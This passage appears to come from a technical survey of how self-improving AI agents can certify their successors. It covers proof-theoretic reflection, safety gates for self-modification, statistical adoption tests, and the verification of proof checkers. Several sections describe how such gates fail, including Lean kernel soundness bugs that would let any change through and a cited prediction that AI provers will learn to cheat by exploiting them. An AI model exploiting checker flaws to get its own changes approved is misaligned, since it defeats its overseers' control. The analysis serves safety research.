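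PA can verify that L is a linear ordering, but not that L has no infinite decreasing sequence. Anyone relying on this theory has to know that iterating reflection along L is legitimate, and the usual reason for thinking so is that L has no infinite decreasing sequence. By the construction of L, knowing this amounts to knowing φ.

Pakhomov and colleagues give Feferman's original bound on the length of the progression as ω^(ω^(ω+1)). They lower it by showing that an ordering of type ω^n + 1 is enough for every true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence. For example, the claim that every kind of fault in a program eventually stops recurring is Π₃, so if it is true, some ordering of type ω + 1 gives a proof of it. The bound is sharp, because some true Π₂ₙ sentences have no proof along any such ordering of type ω^n or less.

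Turing and Feferman used a more restricted set of orderings, the notations in Kleene's O. Each notation comes with programs that give the previous stage, or a sequence of stages leading to a limit. With these notations, Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω^(n+1) + 1 steps are enough to prove a true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence. For n = 0, this is Turing's stage ω+1.

Turing considered measuring the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal at which a progression proves it, but noted that this "presupposes more than is justified". Feferman's bound confirms his doubt, because if the notation can be chosen freely, a progression proves even the hardest arithmetical truths by a fixed stage. Pakhomov and colleagues add that with natural notations, the number of iterations needed does reflect a theory's strength.

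One could instead fix a path through O in advance, which means choosing a notation for each ordinal that a program can describe, so that later choices extend earlier ones. Aaronson relays a reader's report that Feferman found paths along which the iterated theories prove all the true Π1 sentences, and that soon afterwards Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that the theories along other paths miss some. Any path that captures them all must be more complicated to define than O. *Progressions of theories*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that this negative result doesn't depend on how the theories are defined, whereas the completeness theorems rely on convoluted definitions of the theories' axioms. So no chain continued upward by a simple rule will eventually prove every true Π1 sentence.

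### Endless chains downward

When an agent certifies its own successors, the chain runs in the opposite direction, from a certifier to the theory it certifies. This chain always ends if the agents choose their theories from the levels T, T+1, T+2 and so on, but it can go on forever with other theories.

Fallenstein describes such a sequence, worked out with Paul Christiano. For each n, T_n is PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, then T_{n+1} is consistent. Each definition refers to the next, which the diagonal lemma permits. If ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n, PA proves that n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, so T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}).

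It remains to show that the theories are consistent, starting with T_0. The first three steps take place inside ZFC.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. PA can verify what n codes, so the extra axiom of T_n adds nothing, and T_n has the same theorems as PA.
2. T_{n−1} is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), T_{n−2} to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on up to T_0.
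3. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T_0 is consistent.
4. Now suppose T_0 really were inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by calculation, so by step 3 it would prove Con(ZFC), and ZFC would be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

If T_n is consistent, then T_{n+1} is too, because T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}), which is a Π1 claim. So all the theories are consistent. This makes their extra axioms true, so if PA is sound, all the theories are sound.

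An agent with a Π1 goal can therefore start at T_0 and have unlimited generations of descendants, with each parent certifying its successor. Every successor proves less than its parent, but never less than PA. Still, nothing in the sequence certifies T_0, and the argument that T_0 is consistent assumed that ZFC is consistent. Fallenstein notes that the definition can refer to proofs in T_0 instead of ZFC. It is then enough to assume that PA, PA + Con(PA), PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) and all later theories in this series are consistent.

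Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had each already answered a question by Haim Gaifman about such sequences. Łełyk and Walsh state their theorem in two halves:

- A program can list a sequence of sound theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ..., all extending PA, such that T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}) for every n.
- No program can list a sequence of consistent theories extending PA for which PA proves the single sentence "for every n, T_n proves Con(T_{n+1})".

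The two halves are compatible because the first requires only that each link exists, while the second concerns whether PA can prove that they all exist. In Fallenstein's sequence, PA can prove that each individual link exists. To prove by the same reasoning that every link exists, PA would have to prove that no n codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, which is the statement Con(ZFC).

Fallenstein mentions that an argument like Löb's rules out any other proof in PA. Suppose PA proves that every T_n both contains PA and proves Con(T_{n+1}). Let B be the sentence "every T_n is inconsistent".

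1. If PA proves B, then every T_n proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent, because T_n contains PA.
2. Every T_n also proves that T_{n+1} is consistent. So if PA proves B, every T_n is inconsistent, which is what B states.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2, so PA proves □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. By steps 1 and 2, every T_n is then inconsistent.

The same argument works with any sound theory W in place of PA. If all the theories in an endless line are consistent and contain W, W cannot prove that the line never breaks. PA + Con(ZFC) does prove this about Fallenstein's sequence, but the theories in the sequence don't all contain PA + Con(ZFC). The first agent may therefore have endless descendants, each certified by its parent, but proving this in advance requires axioms that some of those agents lack.

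### Stronger certificates

A consistency certificate covers only Π1 goals. If each theory has to prove more than consistency about the next, the chain may have to end after all. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, found how much more each theory must prove before the chain has to end.

A chain of certificates for halting claims can still be endless. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a sequence in which every theory proves only true halting (Σ1) claims and proves that the next theory does the same. The nth theory adds to elementary arithmetic an axiom stating that a certain sound theory has a proof of a false halting claim, and that if p is the code of this proof, the relevant kind of reflection can be iterated p − n times. No such proof exists, so p can only be one of the extra elements of a nonstandard model, and subtracting 1 from it for each successive theory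 never reaches 0. The added axioms are false, but the theories prove no false Σ1 or Π2 claims.

The next kind of certificate, R2, states that every Σ2 claim a theory proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no program can list an endless sequence of theories in which R2 is true of the first theory and each theory proves R2 of the next. Let D be the sentence "some program lists such a sequence". They prove the result by showing that elementary arithmetic (EA) with D added would prove its own consistency.

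1. Assume D, and let T_0, T_1, T_2, ... be such a sequence. The sentence "from T_1 on, every theory proves R2 of the next" is a true Π2 sentence, because it states that for every n a certain proof exists.
2. T_0 is right about Σ2 claims, so adding a true Π2 sentence to T_0 never produces a contradiction. T_0 with the sentence from step 1 added is therefore consistent.
3. T_0 also proves R2(T_1). So the enlarged theory proves that T_1, T_2, T_3, ... is a sequence of the required kind, which gives D.
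4. Since the enlarged theory is consistent and contains EA, EA with D added is consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, EA with D added is therefore inconsistent, so D is false. The argument fails at step 2 if T_0 is right only about Σ1 claims, because T_0 is then guaranteed to be consistent only with true Π1 sentences, and the sentence in step 1 is Π2.

The result covers any line of agents in which one fixed program determines the successive theories. For sequences that no program lists, Łełyk and Walsh find that the answer depends on how the sequence is defined. If the definition specifies each theory's axioms directly, there is an endless sequence for R2 with a Π1 definition. If the definition instead picks out a program for each theory, and each theory must prove that the definition picks out a program for the next theory, there is no endless sequence, even with a Σ2 definition.

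An endless chain can also have certificates for every arithmetical claim at once, but only if the theories are unsound. Łełyk and Walsh present a sequence due to Albert Visser in which each theory is consistent and proves all of uniform reflection for the next, but each is also wrong about some halting claims. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the theories in such a sequence extend PA, every one of them has only nonstandard models, so the unsoundness is unavoidable. Agents reasoning in these theories could each put off pressing the button because each has proved that a later agent will press it.

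For theories that also deal with sets of numbers, the strongest of these results does not require that a program list the sequence of theories. A Π¹₁ claim has the form "for every set of numbers, a certain arithmetical condition holds", such as the claim that an ordering has no infinite decreasing sequence. Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no infinite sequence of extensions of ACA0, all of them right about Π¹₁ claims, in which each proves that the next is right about them. The proof is like the one for R2. If the sentence "there is a sequence that continues from T_1" is true, its form now ensures that T_0 is consistent with it, even if no program lists the sequence. *Incompleteness and Jump Hierarchies* (2019) describes the general method, which is to assume that an endless descent exists, use what remains after the first step to show that this assumption is consistent, and apply Gödel's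 theorem.

| What each theory proves about the next | Whether the line can go on forever |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, even if all the theories are sound |
| It is right about Σ1 claims | Yes, with theories that are right about Σ1 claims |
| It is right about Σ2 claims | No, if the first theory is right about Σ2 claims and a program lists the sequence |
| It is right about Π¹₁ claims | No, if all the theories extend ACA0 and are right about Π¹₁ claims |

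Because these last lines always end, Pakhomov and Walsh can assign every theory of this kind an ordinal, its reflection rank. A theory has rank 0 if it certifies no other theory in this way. Otherwise its rank is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the theories it certifies. Each certified successor has a lower rank than its parent, so the ranks behave like the levels T, T+1, T+2. Unlike those levels, the ranks exist for every theory of this kind, and nobody has to choose them in advance.

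The ranks also avoid Turing's problem with notations, because iterating Π¹₁ reflection α times over ACA0 gives a theory of rank α whichever notation for α one uses. For theories slightly stronger than ACA0, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength. Pakhomov and Walsh (2021), in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*, define this ordinal as the smallest one that is at least as long as every primitive recursive ordering the theory proves to be well-founded. For PA it is ε0, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof.

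### Theories that do not form a ladder

Theories don't form a single ladder of consistency strength, so designers who disagree about two validators can't always find out which is stronger. Hamkins reviews several ways in which the ladder picture fails. Between any two theories of different strength, there are two others that are incomparable with each other. There is also a sentence η for which PA + η and PA + ¬η are incomparable, so PA can't prove a relative certificate in either direction. This η states that for every proof of η in PA + Con(PA), there is a proof of ¬η with a smaller code. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, η has no such proof and is therefore true, so PA + ¬η has a false axiom, but comparing the two theories' consistency strengths doesn't reveal which of them has it.

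Many set theorists reply that such sentences are artificial, and that the theories mathematicians naturally arrive at can be ranked in a single order of strength with no infinite descent. Walsh says that we don't know how to prove this, or even state it precisely, because nobody has a definition of "natural". Hamkins argues against the view with examples he considers natural or nearly so. One kind is the claim that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals, where n is the output of a particular computation. Set theorists often describe large numbers by how to compute them, but a base theory may be unable to settle which of two computations gives the larger number, and the two corresponding claims can then have incomparable strength.

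Another of Hamkins's examples, close to how a careful validator might work, is a program that lists the axioms of ZFC but stops if it finds a ZFC-proof that ZFC is inconsistent. He calls this a cautious enumeration and thinks it is what people would really do, since such a proof would make anyone pause. If ZFC + Con(ZFC) is consistent, the program never stops, so it lists all of ZFC. Yet the statement that the axioms it lists are consistent is strictly weaker than Con(ZFC). A weak theory can't rule out that the program stops. If it did stop, it would have listed only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves every finite part of itself consistent. So a validator that stops using its axioms when they lead to such a proof is easier to certify than an ordinary one, although the two approve exactly the same changes. A program that stops only when it finds an actual contradiction has no such advantage,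 because its consistency statement is equivalent to Con(ZFC).

A doubly cautious program also stops if it finds a ZFC-proof that ZFC proves its own inconsistency, and its consistency statement is even weaker. Repeating this gives an infinite descent in consistency strength among programs that all list ZFC, if slightly stronger consistency assumptions hold. In the descents that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay studied, each theory proves the next consistent. Hamkins's descent is different, because by Gödel's theorem a consistent ZFC can't prove the consistency statement for any of his programs.

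### What the theorems leave to philosophy

Any finite system of consistent certifiers must contain one that no other member certifies. A further certifier outside the system can still prove that one consistent, because for every theory T, the theory T + Con(T) proves that T is consistent. Designers have to stop at some point because they can build and examine only finitely many certifiers.

Whether the last certifier rests on a mere assumption is a philosophical question. The theorems are about proofs in theories whose axioms a program can list, and people may have reasons other than proofs to believe those axioms. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from further beliefs, and on that view a chain of certifiers can properly stop at an uncertified theory. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another. The theorem about circles doesn't refute them,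 because it rules out only mutual consistency proofs. Two theories could still be evidence for each other in weaker ways, for instance by agreeing on many results that people can check.

Infinitists hold that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief. The sequence T, T+1, T+2, ... has the right form, and if T is sound, every certificate in it is correct. But if T has a false axiom, so does every later theory, and all the certificates may still exist. The existence of the chain therefore can't distinguish a sound theory from an unsound one.

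## What a validator that never approves wrongly must refuse

A validator that rejects every change never approves a bad one, but it is useless, so designers also need to know how many good changes a reliable validator will reject. A validator is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. It can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but being both is much harder.

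### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* contains a proof that no gate can be both sound and complete if it is a program that always reaches a decision. The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q has the higher score. Let p be a program that outputs 0 and stops, and let q be a program that does the following on input 0:

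1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets q use its own code in step 1. If the gate accepts the proposal, q scores 0, so the change improves nothing. If the gate rejects it, q scores 1, so the change would have been an improvement. The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another.

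Rice's theorem already implies that no such gate exists, because scoring higher than p is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The construction also produces a specific change on which a given gate fails, and it extends to an easier task. Suppose a program, the picker, only has to choose one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, instead of judging every proposal. It may even read the code that generates the list. Let the first entry be a program that outputs 0 if the picker chooses it and 1 otherwise, and let every other entry be p. If the picker chooses the first entry, that program is no better than p. If it doesn't, the first entry is the only improvement on the list, and the picker has missed it.

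A gate that tosses coins also fails if it must always halt and be wrong with probability at most 1/3. A program could simulate the gate on every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability that it accepts, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a proposer from writing q, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because they assume the gate is a program.

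### Time limits and falling quality

A gate can be both sound and complete if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. If the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, a picker can run every proposal for T steps and return one that beats p. The self-referential candidate now scores 0, because it has to run the picker to compute the picker's choice, and that takes more than T steps.

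However, a series of changes can improve a score with a time limit while making the agent worse. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the bounded score counts only those a program solves within the time limit. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Its successor solves one quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. Each later version likewise solves one more task quickly but one fewer overall. After five changes, the bounded score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program eventually solves has fallen from 10 to 5.

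A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five changes, although none of the programs refers to the gate or tries to exploit it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. A policy like Amin's, which requires every previously successful call to return the same result, would reject even the first change.

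### What a gate that demands proofs gives up

A gate that accepts only what it has proved in V is sound if V is sound. Suppose the gate searches all V-proofs of up to a billion symbols and rejects the self-referential program q if none of them proves that q outputs 1. If the gate found such a proof, it would accept q, and q would output 0. That output could also be proved in V by calculation, so V would be inconsistent. Therefore, if V is consistent, the gate rejects q, and q outputs 1.

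So there is no contradiction, but the gate has refused an improvement. V does prove that q outputs 1, because a complete record of q's run is a proof. That record includes the gate's entire search and is longer than a billion symbols. A gate with a higher limit could accept q, but it would refuse a different program that runs the new gate.

Even a search with no limit would miss some improvements. A program can list every improvement that V proves by going through all the V-proofs, but no program can list every true improvement. If one could, we could pick out the entries in which the new program just outputs 1. The old programs in those entries would be exactly the ones that never output 1 on input 0, and a list of these would let us solve the halting problem. V must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, a program could add those to the list of improvements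 V proves.

With this score, V fails to prove an improvement only when it can't prove the old program's score. If the new program outputs 1, or the old program stops with some other output, V can prove it by running the program. So every improvement V misses replaces a program that runs forever on input 0 but that V can't prove runs forever. If the designers instead ask whether a new program is safe, regardless of the old one, the missing proofs are about the new program.

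### What a stronger theory adds

Suppose a program is acceptable if it never deletes its log. Let r be a program that searches for a V-proof that r never deletes its log, and deletes the log if it finds one. If V proved that r never deletes its log, r would find the proof and delete the log, making the proved claim false. But a consistent V proves no false Π1 claims, so if V is consistent, there is no such proof. Then r never deletes its log and is acceptable, but a validator reasoning in V can never approve it.

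A validator reasoning in V + Con(V) can approve this program, because the argument just given assumes only that V is consistent, which the stronger theory has as an axiom. This validator can also approve everything the old one could. But if V + Con(V) is consistent, the stronger validator can't approve another harmless program, one that searches for proofs in V + Con(V). Each stronger consistent theory of this kind lets a validator approve more acceptable programs than the last, but none lets it approve all of them.

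Nobody has a practical reason to install r, and these theorems give no estimate of how many useful changes a validator would refuse. A refusal also doesn't show whether the change is bad, the proof is too long for the search, or V lacks a needed axiom. Sometimes an engineer can leave V unchanged and get approval by rewriting the program so that a short proof exists.

### The comparison between a classifier and a verifier

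Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to measure how much a gate must refuse in order to stay safe. The gate judges a long series of random changes to a system's parameters. For the nth change, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement:

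- Bounded risk: the sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ... is finite.
- Unbounded utility: the sum TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + ... is infinite.

In this framework, a classifier is a gate that decides using only features it calculates from the changed system. Scrivens assumes that unsafe changes can have any feature values that safe changes can have, so a classifier that accepts some safe changes must also accept some unsafe ones. Under a further assumption about this overlap, TPRₙ is at most C·δₙ^β, where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, the total utility is therefore finite.

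This doesn't rule out every classifier. If δₙ is 1/(n(ln n)²), the total risk is still finite, but δₙ shrinks too slowly for the argument to work. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions.

A separate theorem covers any fixed number of steps. Suppose there are a million steps, the δₙ may total at most 1.0, and the feature values of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart. The best classifier spreads the risk evenly, so at each step it accepts an unsafe change with probability one in a million. Its threshold lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean for unsafe changes and 3.75 above the mean for safe ones. Only about 87 in a million safe changes pass, so the total utility is about 87. Scrivens puts the total for a verifier at about 500,000.

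The verifier in this comparison starts from parameters that have passed a full safety check with a margin m, instead of searching for proofs. For a simulated robot, m is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in the scenarios checked. Suppose moving the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L·d. Any parameters closer than m/L to the starting point are then safe in those scenarios, and the verifier accepts exactly those parameters. If L is correct, it never accepts an unsafe change.

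The figure of 500,000 implies that the verifier accepts half of all safe changes, a rate Scrivens doesn't derive. The measured rates are 0.352 and 0.286, which would give 352,000 and 286,000. The rate also depends heavily on the size of the changes. In the companion experiments, reported in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), the safe region had a radius of about 0.007. The verifier accepted none of 500 changes that typically moved the parameters by about 0.155, and all of 500 that typically moved them by about 0.005.

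A verifier with no false approvals would still beat the classifier's 87 at a much lower rate, about one safe change certified in 11,500. Whether a validator that searches for proofs in V can reach that rate depends on whether the proposer submits programs that have short proofs of safety. The comparison also assumes that the verifier's risk is exactly zero. For such a validator, this requires V to be sound, though consistency is enough if every approval is a Π1 claim. A false axiom could lead to many wrong approvals, because a proposer that has found one bad proof can reuse it.

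The contrast between classifying and verifying is also less sharp than Scrivens suggests. The verifier calculates a change's distance from the starting point and accepts the change if that distance is small enough. A classifier that used this distance as its feature could make the same decisions. The theorem about classifiers wouldn't apply to it, because there are no unsafe changes close to the starting point, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there. The verifier does better because it has the margin and a correct value for L, which the other classifiers lack.

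Utility here counts accepted changes, not how much the system improves. The verifier can accept changes forever while the system stays within the small region around its starting point. In one of Scrivens's experiments, it accepted all 200 steps of a guided search, but performance rose by only about 3%, and the search used 95% of the region's radius. To go further, the system needs a new full safety check and a new region around its current parameters. Scrivens chained ten such regions on a simulated robot arm and obtained further improvement. The method doesn't guarantee that the margin stays large, and if the margin shrinks towards zero, the regions do too.

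For large models, the value of L is only an estimate. Scrivens tested the method on the language model GPT-2, counting a change as safe if it didn't make the model more than twice as bad at predicting text, by a standard measure. Scrivens estimated L from sampled changes and included a safety factor of five. All 50 changes sampled inside the region were safe, but the verifier would have refused 92 safe changes among the 100 sampled outside it.

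### Tests under an error budget

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical self-improving systems have given up the Gödel machine's proofs in favour of statistical estimates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, add a limit on the total risk of error. The designers choose a score between 0 and 1 and a distribution of test cases, and a version's utility is its expected score. They also choose an error budget, such as 5%. Each time the system wants to adopt a candidate, it follows these steps:

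1. Freeze the candidate and the current version.
2. Reserve part of the error budget. For example, test k could receive 5% divided by k(k+1), which gives 2.5% for the first test and about 0.8% for the next. These shares never add up to more than 5%.
3. Draw fresh test cases and run both versions on them.
4. Adopt the candidate only if it passes a test that a candidate with no real improvement would pass with at most the reserved probability.

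Wu and colleagues add up the reserved probabilities to prove that the system has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting a candidate that isn't an improvement, however many tests it runs. So there is at least a 95% chance that the system's utility never falls. The guarantee doesn't imply that utility will ever rise, since a system that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

This gate can meet both of Scrivens's conditions if good candidates keep arriving, because it can collect more evidence as its tests become stricter. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 test cases are enough to give a candidate whose expected score is 0.1 higher than the current version's a 90% chance of adoption in the first test, and about 10,000 are enough in the millionth. Without more evidence, the system eventually stops improving. Wu and colleagues show that the expected number of adoptions is finite if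 there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence in any one test can favour a candidate.

Controlling the total error also makes the gate refuse good changes. In simulations with mostly small improvements, Wu and colleagues compared their gate with one that allowed a 5% error in every test. Over 40 rounds, their gate adopted an average of 0.32 improvements and the other adopted 1.30. Their gate adopted a change that wasn't an improvement in about 0.15% of runs, compared with about 3.9% for the other. Nearly all these errors were changes that made no difference, so the stricter gate prevented very little harm.

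Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on an image classifier. A candidate produced by further training was right where the current version was wrong on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws, and the reverse happened on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but its counts were 401 and 405, so the system kept the version it had.

The guarantee holds only if the test cases come from the chosen distribution and the system does not choose the candidate after seeing them. The system must also install exactly the version that it tested. The program that runs the tests, the test data and the record of the error budget must all be out of the candidates' reach. Wu and colleagues call these parts the protected verification layer, and a change to any of them needs a separate argument. The statistical approach therefore relies on a fixed outer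 level, as a gate with a fixed validator does.

The test doesn't require the designers to believe the axioms of a strong theory, but it gives a weaker certificate than a proof would. It concerns an average over the chosen cases, so an agent with a better average may still do something disastrous on a rare input. An agent that never deletes its log in 25,000 independent trials could still delete it in about one case in 8,000, since an agent with that failure rate has a 4% to 5% chance of passing all the trials. If V is consistent, a proof in V that the program never deletes its log covers every input.

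## What reasons there are to believe the validator's own axioms

Designers who accept a validator without a certificate need other reasons to trust it. The program that checks V-proofs must accept only real V-proofs. The axioms of V must also be consistent, and if the validator certifies more than Π1 claims, the axioms must not imply anything false about which programs halt. Evidence that the program works is usually not evidence that the axioms are true.

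### Provers that verify provers

Many people who use proof checkers don't worry about bugs in them. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison, 2006) summarizes their view that bugs happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results, and that even the flakiest prover is far more reliable than most human proofs. Harrison nevertheless set out to verify HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL) whose kernel has only about 400 lines of code.

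HOL starts with a type of truth values and an infinite type of individuals. For any two types, it has a type of functions from one to the other, so it includes functions of individuals, functions of those functions, and so on. It is much stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA) and much weaker than ZFC.

By Gödel's theorem, a consistent HOL doesn't prove Con(HOL). Harrison used HOL Light to prove two results close to it:

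- HOL with one added axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL alone proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The added axiom provides a collection large enough to contain a copy of every type. If the individuals are the natural numbers, HOL has a type as large as the collection of all sets of numbers, another as large as the collection of all sets of those sets, and so on. HOL can't prove that a collection larger than all of these exists, but ZF can, so anyone who accepts ordinary set theory already accepts the axiom. Without the axiom of infinity, there may be only one individual, in which case every type is finite and the natural numbers are enough to model them all.

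The result without infinity is useful even though people who use HOL rely on infinite types. Almost all the coding errors found in HOL provers involved renaming variables, and such an error produces a contradiction with or without infinity. For example, take a function that receives a truth value called x, ignores it, and always returns some other object, also called x, whose type is still open. If the user then decides that this object is a truth value too, the two x's become the same variable, and the function returns whatever it receives. A correct kernel has to rename one of them. Harrison's proof rules out such errors in his model of the kernel without a new axiom.

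The model left out HOL's rules for defining new constants and types. It also simplified the programming language, OCaml, which at the time let a program alter the text of a name after the kernel had used it.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules of definition, working in HOL4, another prover for HOL. Their theorems assume, as a hypothesis rather than a new axiom, that some relation behaves like membership in Zermelo's set theory, an ancestor of ZFC without the axiom of replacement. Under this hypothesis, HOL's rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, and its rules of definition never turn a theory that has a model into one that has none. To conclude that HOL with all its axioms is consistent, they also had to assume that this universe of sets contains an infinite set.

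They then wrote a version of HOL Light's kernel, proved that it follows the rules, and translated it automatically into CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical definition. The translation produces a proof of correctness for each function in the kernel. While doing this, they found several errors in an older formal description of HOL's meaning. That description had been written for a prover called ProofPower, and nobody had proved anything about it. *Candle* (2025) extends the work to a complete prover and to the machine code that the processor runs. It proves that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic.

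These theorems show that HOL is consistent and that its theorems are true in a model that contains the ordinary natural numbers, so anyone who accepts the hypothesis about sets can rely on HOL's proofs that programs halt. HOL proves uniform reflection for PA, so a prover like Candle could serve as the validator for an agent that reasons in PA. Its designers would have to believe HOL's axioms, but not those of ZFC.

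A logic can verify a weaker logic without any special hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Milawa, a prover whose logic is weaker than HOL. Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis used HOL4 to prove that the machine code running Milawa prints only true theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted more, a reflection principle that connects HOL with a model of HOL inside HOL itself. This requires an assumption that they intend to match the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, which ZFC can't prove if ZFC is consistent.

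One objection is that a bug in HOL Light may have produced Harrison's proof that HOL Light has no such bugs. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had noticed anywhere else would have to appear in exactly this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different program. Kumar and colleagues similarly say that something has to be trusted in the end, but it needn't be HOL4, because other programs can check the proofs HOL4 exports.

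### Lean's kernel

Amin's gate accepts whatever Lean's kernel has accepted, and Lean is harder to verify than HOL Light. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n. Nobody ever reported a bug in Lean 3's kernel that allowed a false proof. Lean 4 extended the kernel, largely to make it faster, and the extensions introduced several such bugs.

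In response, Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original. Since its code is in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove theorems about it. Gödel's theorem limits how far they can go. Carneiro thinks it unlikely that Lean can prove that a checker for its own logic always finishes, because such proofs generally need large cardinals about as strong as the logic itself. (In fact some of Lean's calculations go on forever, so the checker gives up after 1,000 nested calls.)

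While formalizing the 2019 proof, Carneiro found a mistake in the part meant to show that an expression can't have two really different types. That part sorted derivations into levels and assumed that combining derivations at levels i and j gives one at the higher of the two levels, when it may give one at level i + j. The consistency proof still holds because it can avoid this part, but a proof that the checker is correct needs some form of the claim about types. In the latest version of the paper, Carneiro proves parts of the checker correct and reports that the work exposed a bug, now fixed, that allowed false proofs.

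The largest remaining gap concerns inductive types, such as lists and trees, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a January POPL talk, confirms that nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

Six months later, a bug came to light in the Lean kernel's treatment of certain nested inductive types, which had let some expressions bypass its checks. On 25 July 2026, a repository appeared with an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof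 to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

It was the second such bug in a week. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Hulin's bug did not affect Lean's recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the bug behind the Collatz disproof did.

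In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a tiny false proof made possible by a flaw outside the kernel, in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. A Lean proof may rely on the result of running compiled code, and anyone who accepts such a proof must also trust the compiler and the functions it uses. Designers can have their gate reject these proofs.

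So the view that bugs rarely lead to apparent proofs of real results fails once someone is looking for the bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online wager, includes a prediction that AI systems trained to produce Lean proofs will learn to exploit such bugs, because this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The danger is greater for a validator than for a mathematician. Before the July fix, anyone who knew about the bug could have used it to get any change accepted by a gate that relied on Lean's kernel.

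### Agreement between independent checkers

Lean's developers encourage others to write their own kernels, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that running either one alone would not. Besides the original kernel, which is written in C++, the developers list Lean4Lean and two kernels written in Rust, nanoda and nanobruijn.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that two of these checkers, Lean's kernel and nanoda, accepted the Collatz disproof. According to Lean's notes on the fix, nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the same proof could exploit an unrelated bug in nanoda.

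Independent checkers rarely all miss the same accidental error, but a proposer who can study them may find a flaw in each, related or not, and write one proof that exploits them all. More checkers still help, because the proposer must then find more flaws. A gate can also keep some of its checkers secret.

Some of the checkers are also not fully independent of each other. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page lists an experimental checker that began as a copy of nanoda. It rejected all 49 bad test proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones, but it may have inherited mistakes from nanoda that the tests don't cover. Lean4Lean closely follows the structure of the C++ kernel, and Carneiro found that most of Lean4Lean's bugs and oddities also occur in the C++ kernel. This similarity makes a proof about Lean4Lean strong evidence about the C++ code, but it also makes Lean4Lean less valuable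 as an independent check.

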